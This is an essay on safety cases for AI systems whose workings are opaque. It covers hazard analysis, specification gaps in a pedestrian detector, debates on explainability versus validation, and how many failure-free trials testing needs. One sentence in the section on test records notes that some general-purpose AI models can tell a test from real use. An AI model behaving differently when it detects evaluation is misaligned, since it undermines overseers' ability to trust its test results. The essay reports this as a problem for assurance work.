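# Safety cases for AI systems whose abilities their designers cannot explain

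## What a safety case is and which of its steps fail for learned systems

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, and regulators read them before they let the plant or platform operate. Car makers and healthcare providers have since adopted them, and some developers of general-purpose AI now include them in their safety policies. Most of these arguments depend on the designers' knowledge of why the system works. Designers know much less about this when a system gets its abilities from training on data, so parts of the usual argument fail.

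Four terms recur in safety cases. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as brakes that do not respond. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is whatever establishes a fact that people can rely on, such as a test result, a measurement or a simulation. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Without it, a regulator has to guess why the test reports matter. In practice, claims form a tree. "The car stops for obstacles" might rest on "the controller orders enough braking" and "the brakes deliver what the controller orders", and the claim about the brakes might rest on measurements from a test track.

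### Where safety cases came from

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to keep an adequate safety case. The idea then spread to other industries, mostly after disasters, according to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an Australian offshore safety official. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident followed at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. By 1984, British law required manufacturers with major hazards on site to write a safety report. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988.

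Under all of these regimes, whoever creates a risk has to analyse it. The operator writes the case, and an independent regulator challenges it and can prohibit the activity. The operator is also a reader of the case, arguably the main one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British inspectors, gives the primary purpose as equipping the operator to run the facility safely. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case. While preparing its case, the owner of one 1970s oil platform discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on the modifications. But a case can also merely rubber-stamp a decision already taken, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

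### How engineers build a conventional case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, describe the traditional process in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), using an aircraft autopilot as the running example. Engineers start with the environment the system will operate in, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail. They then write requirements, which state the effects the system should have on that environment. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, the autopilot must keep the aircraft within a given altitude range.

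Next, the engineers look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command. One common method is to consider what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. For each hazard, they write safety requirements, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. They then check that these requirements deal with the hazards, and often find that a fix has created a new hazard. If they add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, for example, they have to consider what happens when it fails. They repeat the process until they find no new hazards.

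Next, the engineers write the specification, which describes what the machine will do to bring about the outcomes in the world that the requirements describe. A learned component (one whose behaviour came from training on data rather than from a programmer) can easily have a requirement and no specification. Finally, the engineers build the system and make three checks on the result.

The checks come from a working group that grew out of a 2015 workshop of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum, gives their official wording. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby restate them in terms of requirements and specifications:

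- **Intent:** the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the specification demands.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the implementation that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect. A programmer who needs two trigonometric functions may install a whole library of them, and somebody has to show that the rest of the library does no harm.

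Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively demonstrated that these three are enough, but they capture what a safety case for conventional software is meant to show.

### A brake controller

In a hypothetical car, a hand-written controller receives the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and decides when to brake. The hazards are easy to list: braking too late, not braking, and braking hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. The requirement is that the car stops short of any obstacle in its path and does not brake hard when the path is clear.

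The specification could be a single formula. The controller orders full braking when the distance to the obstacle falls below

v·t + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a margin of 2 metres, this comes to 3 + 16 + 2, or about 21 metres.

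An engineer can check intent here by hand. If the brakes deliver 7 m/s², the car stops with two metres to spare. The engineer can use the same arithmetic to find a gap in the specification. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the braking term alone grows to 28 metres, and the car hits the obstacle. The engineer can then have the specification corrected before anyone writes code.

To check that the code is correct, a reviewer matches each line to a term in the formula. One line squares the speed, and another divides by twice the deceleration. Testers can then try distances just above and just below 21 metres, knowing that nothing unexpected happens in between because they can see how the calculation works.

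For innocuity, suppose the code also contains a routine that mechanics use to release the brakes in the workshop, which is not part of the driving requirements. The team has to show that this routine cannot run while the wheels are turning. They can do so because they can find the routine, read it and list every place in the program that calls it.

### A pedestrian detector

The same car might also have a pedestrian detector, a neural network that locates people in camera images and gives their positions to the brake controller.

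The hazard analysis is much the same as before. The detector might miss a person, report them in the wrong place or too late, or report someone who is not there. We can identify these failures without looking inside the network. The system requirement is also unchanged, since the car still has to avoid hitting people. We can use the controller's arithmetic to calculate that, at 54 km/h on a dry road, the detector has to report a person before the car is within 21 metres of them.

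The step that fails for learned systems is the specification. An ordinary high-definition colour image is an array of about six million numbers, and a full specification would have to state which of those arrays contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a rule, which is why the engineers trained a network. They could try to list situations instead, but the list quickly gets long. On an overview page at SRI, the research institute in California, Rushby says he heard that, for one set of scenarios, 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other half took 5,287. These figures are second-hand, but the pattern is plausible, and it means a team could write down the common cases in a week and still have half the accidents outside its specification.

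A fatal crash in Arizona shows what an unlisted case can look like. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using data from the laser sensor, it then classified her as "other", as a vehicle, as each of those in alternation, as a bicycle, as unknown, and as a bicycle again, but never as a pedestrian. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never determined where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensors. They note that newer methods are better, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

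Without a full specification, the intent check has nothing to compare with the requirements. Correctness is also hard to establish, because the implementation consists of millions or sometimes billions of numerical weights, and no weight corresponds to "person" or "pushing a bicycle" in the way that a line of code corresponds to v². Testers can compare the network's outputs with labelled images, but this only measures its performance on a sample. There are no strong methods for guaranteeing that a network that classifies its training examples correctly will do the same for similar images. Researchers have flipped classifications by changing pictures in ways that no human would notice, and by putting small stickers on real traffic signs.

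Aviation bodies also recognise this gap. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft, note in their slides (2025) that current certification assumes designs made by humans for humans, with source code that traces to functional requirements.

Innocuity may be the hardest of the three to show. The network could contain the equivalent of the workshop routine, such as a tendency to miss people who stand in a certain kind of shadow. The stickers show that networks do learn responses nobody asked for. But no one can separate the weights that serve the requirement from the extra ones, so no one can show that the extras are harmless.

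Developers can still write something under each of the three headings, but the evidence is weaker than what a reviewer gets from reading code. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study of a network that uses camera images to help line an aircraft up with the runway's centre after touchdown. They carried out a hazard assessment, wrote requirements at several levels, and then built arguments for intent, correctness and innocuity. For evidence, they had to draw on different material, such as the training data, the network's measured accuracy and robustness, and the conditions it might meet. The use case was hypothetical, and they say the approach needs more work.

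According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software departed from its specification. They trace the failures to the requirements, as in the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the safety analysis did not deal with a single faulty sensor pushing the nose down. With learned components, engineers can no longer rely on checking software against its specification, the step with the excellent record, and they still depend on the requirements, which were already causing the accidents. A general-purpose model is harder to assess than a component with one known job because it can end up in almost any application, so even the hazards are hard to list in advance.

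### How rare a failure has to be

How much this matters depends on the safety target. For commercial aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the target is roughly 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour.

Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so one possible target for self-driving cars is no more than one death per billion miles. At 30 mph that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round up to 10⁻⁷. This is looser than the requirement for aircraft, but they doubt the public would accept it. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, compared with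 about 3,200 traffic deaths there now. If self-driving cars have to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, their requirement will be as strict as the one for aircraft, or stricter.

They attach rough labels to these rates. "Weak" assurance supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³, "modest" 10⁻⁶ and "strong" 10⁻⁹, while systems that might threaten humanity's survival could need "exceptional" assurance, at 10⁻¹². They admit that these allocations are speculative.

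A stricter target needs a stronger argument, because each kind of evidence can support claims only up to a certain level of reliability. Around 10⁻³, operating experience, statistical testing and some analysis might be enough. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, testing cannot provide enough evidence, since a billion hours is about 115,000 years, and the team needs good reasons to believe that the design contains no faults. Feakins and colleagues attribute aircraft safety to engineering decisions made throughout development, not to the absence of crashes in tests. The same pedestrian detector could be acceptable if it only sounds a chime for an attentive driver, but nowhere near acceptable if the vehicle relies on it alone to detect pedestrians.

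### What can fill the gap

Three kinds of argument could replace the missing understanding. In a behavioural argument, developers cite a system's performance in tests, trials or use as evidence that it is safe. A company makes this kind of argument when it reports ten million miles driven without a death.

A process argument is based on how people specified, trained, checked and managed the system. The evidence might be a record of where the training images came from and who checked the labels.

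In a containment argument, the claim is that limits or guards outside the opaque part prevent harm, whatever that part does. If conventional navigation software turns a drone back at the edge of its permitted airspace, the drone stays in that airspace however the AI flying it behaves.

Bloomfield and Rushby classify safety cases mainly by how much trust each places in the AI component. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers try to justify confidence in the component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Behavioural and process arguments mostly belong here. Under the "dependability" perspective, developers trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which they can assure by conventional methods. Engineers have long treated off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin this way. A safety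 case can fall anywhere between these two perspectives.

Bloomfield and Rushby openly favour the dependability end. They complain that approaches at the other end often fail to assess realistically what harm could occur and how much confidence is needed that it will not. In their paper on where assurance might go wrong, they say that mitigating a model's risks by adjusting the same model is like having a fox guard the henhouse.

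The complaint seems fair at 10⁻⁹, but their own approach has trouble with the pedestrian detector. A guard could easily check the car's decisions with the braking formula if it had the distance to the person, but in this car that distance comes from the detector. A second detector would probably be a learned component too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and conclude that systems that must perceive their surroundings need both perspectives. Sometimes the designers can change the job instead, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, where it no longer needs sophisticated perception. That isn't possible for a car in city traffic, so its safety case has to rely to some extent on the detector.

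## What it means that designers cannot explain a system

The car's safety case has to rely partly on a pedestrian detector that its engineers cannot explain. "Cannot explain" can mean several things, and only some of them matter for safety.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The engineers know how they trained the detector. They chose the images, the layout of the network and the procedure that adjusts the weights, and they could repeat the training. But Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes the algorithm that does the learning from the algorithm that the learning produces. The engineers wrote the learning algorithm, but they know the resulting one only as a very long list of numbers.

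Designers can also predict what the detector will do, but only in the weak sense that they can compute its output from an image and the weights, which is just running the network. For a safety case, an engineer has to say beforehand how the detector will treat a whole class of images, such as those of people in wheelchairs at dusk. The possible inputs are endless, so according to Creel this kind of prediction requires a model of the system and of how it handles them.

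People can predict well what a system will do without knowing why it does it. Creel's example is Ray Fair's 1978 election model, in which the party in power wins re-election when the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but nobody can tell from it alone when it would stop holding.

Finally, explaining a system can mean telling a user why it produced a particular output. The engineers of the brake controller know exactly why the car braked, even if the passenger is never told. LIME, a tool that fits a simple approximation around a single prediction, might show a doctor that a flu diagnosis rested on sneezing and a headache, even though the workings of the diagnostic model remain unknown. The doctor may still have no reason to accept the diagnosis. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how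 a reasoner reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement is a good one.

### Secrecy and complexity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for trusting the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given what humans are like.

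Because opacity is relative to a person, a trade secret counts as opacity. If a company refuses to publish its braking formula, the controller is opaque to the regulator but not to the company, and the company can fix this by handing over the formula. Creel excludes such cases and considers only opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. The pedestrian detector has this kind of opacity, because even if its makers published every weight, the regulator would understand it no better than they do.

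Complexity is harder to separate out. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run so many calculations so quickly that no human could follow them. Creel replies that speed can't be the issue, since even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow, and a programmer can still check it afterwards from the code and logs. Size does matter, because programmers add to climate models over many years and patch them with fixes that have no scientific rationale, until nobody can say what the whole model computes.

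The detector differs from ordinary software in more than size. When a network misses a pedestrian, there is no faulty line of code to look for. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had not known about. Those programs were large and confusing, but their lines of code were supposed to do particular jobs, so someone could find the faulty one and correct it.

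Humphreys's definition also covers too much. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take it to mean that humans cannot access and check every step of a justification, and they accept that most computational science is opaque in this sense. *Opacity thought through* gives a more useful definition for safety cases, in which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By that definition, the detector is very opaque and the brake controller is barely opaque, even though nobody follows what each of the controller's transistors does.

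Durán and Formanek argue that people can trust a simulation or other process they cannot inspect if they have outside evidence that it is reliable, such as checks against real data, the history of the technique and the judgement of experts. They call this computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning and adds that reliability is more than a track record. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet.

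Durán is a leading defender of trusting opaque systems, but doesn't think a high score is enough to justify that trust. Durán's cautionary example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. To rule out a fluke, Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. Durán still thinks nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because this network classified them as one, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and the network was given only photos of faces.

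### London's argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against demanding explanations, using medicine as the example. It runs roughly like this:

1. People who demand explanations have something like structural engineering in mind. Engineers know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and they can explain each decision.
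2. Medicine has rarely had this sort of knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and the reason it works is still uncertain.
3. Confident theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.
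4. A careful trial can establish that a treatment works when nobody knows why.
5. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand has a cost, which patients pay in missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London concludes that careful validation matters more than explanation when causal knowledge is incomplete. London also calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" if there is no evidence of an offsetting benefit.

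The history in the second and third premises is hard to dispute, and London gives more examples. Researchers had to stop one trial of beta-carotene early because the participants taking it, who were already at high risk of lung cancer, were developing the disease more often than those not taking it. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was presumably a plausible explanation of why each would work.

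London wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks for which it has been validated, and wants developers to look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down. In London's view, then, doing well on a test is not enough to justify trusting a system.

The first premise also limits where the argument applies. London accepts that explanations can support reliability where the causal knowledge is good, and our causal knowledge of a car's brakes is closer to that of a bridge than to that of lithium. The pedestrian detector is somewhere in between, because engineers understand stopping distances very well but have no theory of which pixels make a person. Drugs and cars also have different targets. A drug can be worth taking even if it harms some patients, as long as it does more good than harm. The car may need to keep dangerous failures to a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and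 ordinary clinical trials are not designed to detect anything so rare.

### The pneumonia model

The most common counterexample to London's argument is a set of models from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The most accurate was a neural network. A less accurate model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

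Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals treated them as an emergency, often in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have turned away the people who most needed a bed. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the models, thinks the neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on real patients and chose a simpler statistical model.

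London argues that the model was right but people were using it to answer the wrong question. It predicted the risk of death under usual care, and asthmatics who receive that care do die less often. A hospital could even use it to find other patients who would benefit from more aggressive treatment. According to London, the developers needed to identify which decisions their data could support, then validate those specific decisions. Caruana (2022) partly agrees. The slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* describe the original model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

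The researchers found the problem by reading the rule, and they knew enough medicine to see that it was absurd as advice. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because those asthmatics had also received intensive care, so the wrong lesson would have scored as a correct prediction. Testing would have exposed the error only if the hospital had let the network decide who got treated and then counted the deaths. Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical.

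Years later, the researchers fitted a newer kind of readable model and found that a history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, they believe the old neural network had learned these patterns too. Nobody had known, because the rule-based model happened not to contain them. London could reply that a careful team would have asked about treatment before any trial. In hindsight that's true of asthma, but the team missed the other two patterns even though they knew from asthma that something like this could happen.

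So validation works as London says if someone validates the right decision. An explanation can show, before anyone gets hurt, that they are about to validate the wrong one.

### Clinicians who want explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether, but they argue, for three reasons, that it does not settle which system to prefer.

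They start with what clinicians want. In one set of interviews, some medical practitioners thought the software's job was to point out suspicious regions for a pathologist to examine, and one said that for this it "doesn't have to be very accurate". If doctors refuse to use a black box, its accuracy helps nobody, even if their refusal is a prejudice. This seems right about hospitals, but it is about getting people to use a product. It doesn't apply to the brake controller, which has no preferences, and in the second before a collision no passenger will study how the detector reached its output.

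They also argue that accurate diagnoses do not automatically make patients healthier. Doctors have to interpret the output, and experts are more likely to reject good advice from a system that seems opaque to them. London could accept nearly all of this, because he had already called for trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients. If doctors in such a trial ignored the software's advice, the results would reflect that.

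Their last reason, which they mention only in passing, could be the strongest objection to London's fifth premise. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth, particularly for structured data such as medical records. Caruana's team likewise found that its newer readable models appeared to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems. If a readable model performs just as well, London's argument is no reason to choose the opaque one. It is less clear that readable models can match opaque ones on camera images, although Rudin has pointed to some networks that researchers made more interpretable without losing much accuracy.

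### Are drugs a fair comparison?

An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as it did last year, but a developer can change a network's weights overnight, and the new version is in effect a new drug. London acknowledges that training the same network from different starting settings can also produce a different model. Developers can address this by freezing the version that people tested and testing again after every change. This is expensive but straightforward, and London already asks for continued auditing.

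New inputs are a bigger problem. Doctors face them too, since patients in a clinic often differ from the people in the trial, and doctors have to guess how age or another illness will affect the result. But a doctor prescribing lithium can look up who was in the trials, and has some idea from physiology and long experience of which differences tend to matter, such as that kidney disease might and hair colour almost certainly doesn't. With a network, nobody knows in advance which differences matter, and nobody would have expected a small sticker on a traffic sign to be one of them.

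IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates the risk. Durán describes it as a success in the United States but notes reports that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. Some of the mismatch could reflect disagreement between doctors in different countries rather than software error. Either way, the American results were a poor guide to its results elsewhere.

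London's drug comparison is therefore a good argument against the claim that nobody should ever use something they cannot explain, but a weaker reason to expect that a system will keep behaving as it did in the trial.

### What a driving test tells us

People can't always explain their own thinking either. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many of our brain processes are inaccessible to us. A page about explanation in medicine from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives the example of a radiologist whose colleagues trust her judgement although she can't fully say how she recognises a malignant tumour.

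We license people to drive on little evidence. A driving test takes less than an hour and covers a few junctions, some parking and whatever traffic is on the road. The examiner does not know how the candidate's visual system works, and does not check that the candidate can recognise a pedestrian in a red coat or knows that a woman pushing a bicycle is a person.

A driving test can be short because we already know a lot about how people generalise. Anyone old enough to take it has spent years recognising other people in different light and clothing, and wants to avoid a fatal crash. We have also watched many millions of people drive after passing similar tests, so we know the usual causes of failure, such as drink, tiredness and showing off, and have laws aimed at several of them.

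If the Uber software had passed the same driving test as a human, the examiner could not have assumed that it also had a human driver's background abilities. In Arizona, the software had a woman with a bicycle in view for several seconds and never classified her as a pedestrian. A human driver can also fail to see someone in the dark, but one who has seen her for that long usually recognizes her as a person.

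Passing a driving test hardly proves that a person is a safe driver, since new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. People also sometimes drive drunk, which a network never does. Engineers could learn from experience how a particular family of networks tends to fail, much as we have with people. But they would have to show that what they learned still applied after each retraining, whereas we can be fairly confident that next year's learner drivers will have the same kind of brain as this year's.

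A safety case therefore needs some reason to think that performance in the tested cases will carry over to others, but this does not strictly have to be an account of the mechanism. For a brake controller, the reason comes from the formula, while for people, most of it comes from our long experience with other humans.

### Two systems with the same test record

Two hypothetical pedestrian detectors make exactly the same mistakes on the same test. One is a neural network that nobody understands. The other uses a laser scanner and simple code to report any solid object more than half a metre tall in the car's path. Does it matter that engineers understand the second one?

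Suppose that the test covered situations making up 95% of the operational profile, meaning the situations the detector will meet in use, with how often each occurs. In those situations, both systems miss one person in 10,000. The overall miss rate for either system is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × q

where q is the miss rate in the 5% of situations that nobody tested. If q is the same as in the test, the system misses one person in 10,000 overall. If it misses everybody in the untested situations, it misses about one in 20. The test record is compatible with both.

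The laser system's engineers have grounds for putting a limit on q. If the untested cases are people in wheelchairs, in fancy dress or pushing bicycles, the engineers can point out that the code's output depends only on size and position, not on clothing or bicycles. They might therefore argue that q is at most one in 1,000, which would put the overall rate at about one in 7,000. They can also foresee failures, such as missing a person lying in the road, so they know to test for these or add another sensor. The network might do better or worse than the laser system in these cases, but its engineers have no comparable argument.

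Understanding how a system works can lower confidence in it. Suppose the engineers discovered that the network relied on the striped markings of pedestrian crossings, which appeared in nearly all the test images. Its record would be unchanged, but they would be right to take it off the road because they would have learned that q was probably very poor.

If the test were a large random sample of the situations the car will really meet, and those situations never changed, no category would go untested and understanding the system would add little to the estimated miss rate. A sceptic could therefore object that the example depends entirely on the 5%, and London's argument is strongest under these conditions. But streets change, as the arrival of electric scooters showed, and some of the situations that matter most are so rare that a random sample of any practical size would miss them.

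An explanation can be wrong, as the surgeons' understanding of breast cancer was, and then the estimate of q is wrong as well. The engineers should therefore use the explanation to make predictions about new cases and check some of those predictions. If they predict that the laser system will report a dummy in a wheelchair and it doesn't, they have misunderstood something, and they should stop relying on their estimate until they know what. An explanation that has passed several such checks deserves more weight in a safety case than one that only sounds plausible.

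The testers of the brake controller needed to try only a few distances because they had the formula. In a safety argument, an explanation gives grounds for conclusions about situations that nobody has tested. An explanation written for the user often can't do this. Passengers might like a dashboard message saying that the car braked for a pedestrian, but engineers can't use it to predict whether the car will brake for the next one.

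## How much a test record can show

When a company concludes that its self-driving cars are safe enough to sell because they have covered ten million miles without a death, its behavioural argument needs five premises:

1. The cars drove so far that, at an unacceptable death rate, somebody would probably have died.
2. The miles came from the operational profile, with motorways, school runs and icy mornings in roughly the proportions that customers will meet.
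3. Whoever scored the drives could tell a success from a failure.
4. The cars on sale are the same as the cars in the test.
5. The roads will stay much as they were.

Most of the mathematics is about how many miles are enough, but the other premises can fail however far the cars drive.

### Objections that more miles do not answer

A test fleet rarely drives in the same mix of conditions as the fleet in service. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive, and that safe driving in summer is poor evidence of safety in winter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had already pointed out that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others,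 and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Some general-purpose AI models can also tell a test from real use, which makes their test records harder to interpret.

Deaths are easy to count as failures, but they are so rare that engineers would like to count something more common, such as dangerous decisions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's next move or intervenes. If it allows the move, analysts can watch what happens. If it brakes and nobody gets hurt, they can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened without braking, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on the simulation. The log may also lack detail,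 for example if it records that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to use it cautiously.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues against measuring safety by counting disengagements, the occasions when a human safety driver takes over. Drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable, and sometimes miss a danger that passes only by luck. As the car improves, they may trust it more and watch it less, so the count can fall partly because the supervision got worse. Even a real downward trend doesn't show that the latest software update was an improvement.

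Updates are also the main threat to the assumption that the system stays the same. Manufacturers of self-driving cars change the software frequently, and traffic changes too, partly because more of the cars are self-driving. The old record keeps some value after these changes, but someone has to justify how much.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that all of those premises hold, and that each trial independently fails with the same probability p. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, we can look for the value at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

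(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this record. The probability that the system is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

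For the company with ten million clean miles, the limit is one death per 3.3 million miles. American drivers killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so the record is compatible with a car about 27 times as deadly as a human driver.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American think tank, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. To show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as the 2013 average for human drivers, they would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years. The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with some deaths occurring, would take about 5 billion miles by RAND's method.

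*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's yellow taxis as a benchmark for serious crashes. The fleet had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Three times that distance is about 400 million miles, which the fleet of 13,437 taxis would take about five months to drive.

Aircraft need a much longer test record. To support a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the formula requires 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years.

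These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and a thousand consecutive video frames of the same empty road are not independent trials. If an engineer has little other evidence and can't rule out that successes come in streaks, a long clean run might come from a mediocre system in the middle of a streak. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, in the worst case, further clean runs eventually lower the engineer's confidence. But with somewhat different prior beliefs, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), assuming independence gives nearly the same confidence as a cautious calculation that allows for correlation.

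### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that aviation needs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examines the possible ways around this limit.

Engineers could test many copies at once to save time. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing a single copy would take over a million years on average to produce one failure. Testing ten thousand copies would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

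Computing has become much cheaper since then. Looking back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that scores the results is right. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can afford.

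Testing faster than real time can work if the system acts rarely. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. But the same tests save no time for a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second, or for a car's pedestrian detector, which handles inputs at a similar rate.

A more popular idea is to find faults, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where a nearly twelvefold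 increase in testing time improved the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones can be very rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to find out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

Finally, engineers could have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much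 testing as showing that a single program's failures are.

Butler and Finelli concluded that industry had to relax its targets or give up trying to demonstrate them by experiment, and they liked neither option. Civil aviation in effect took the second. Its software standards set no numerical target for the errors left after checking and call for evidence of good practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

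### Even odds

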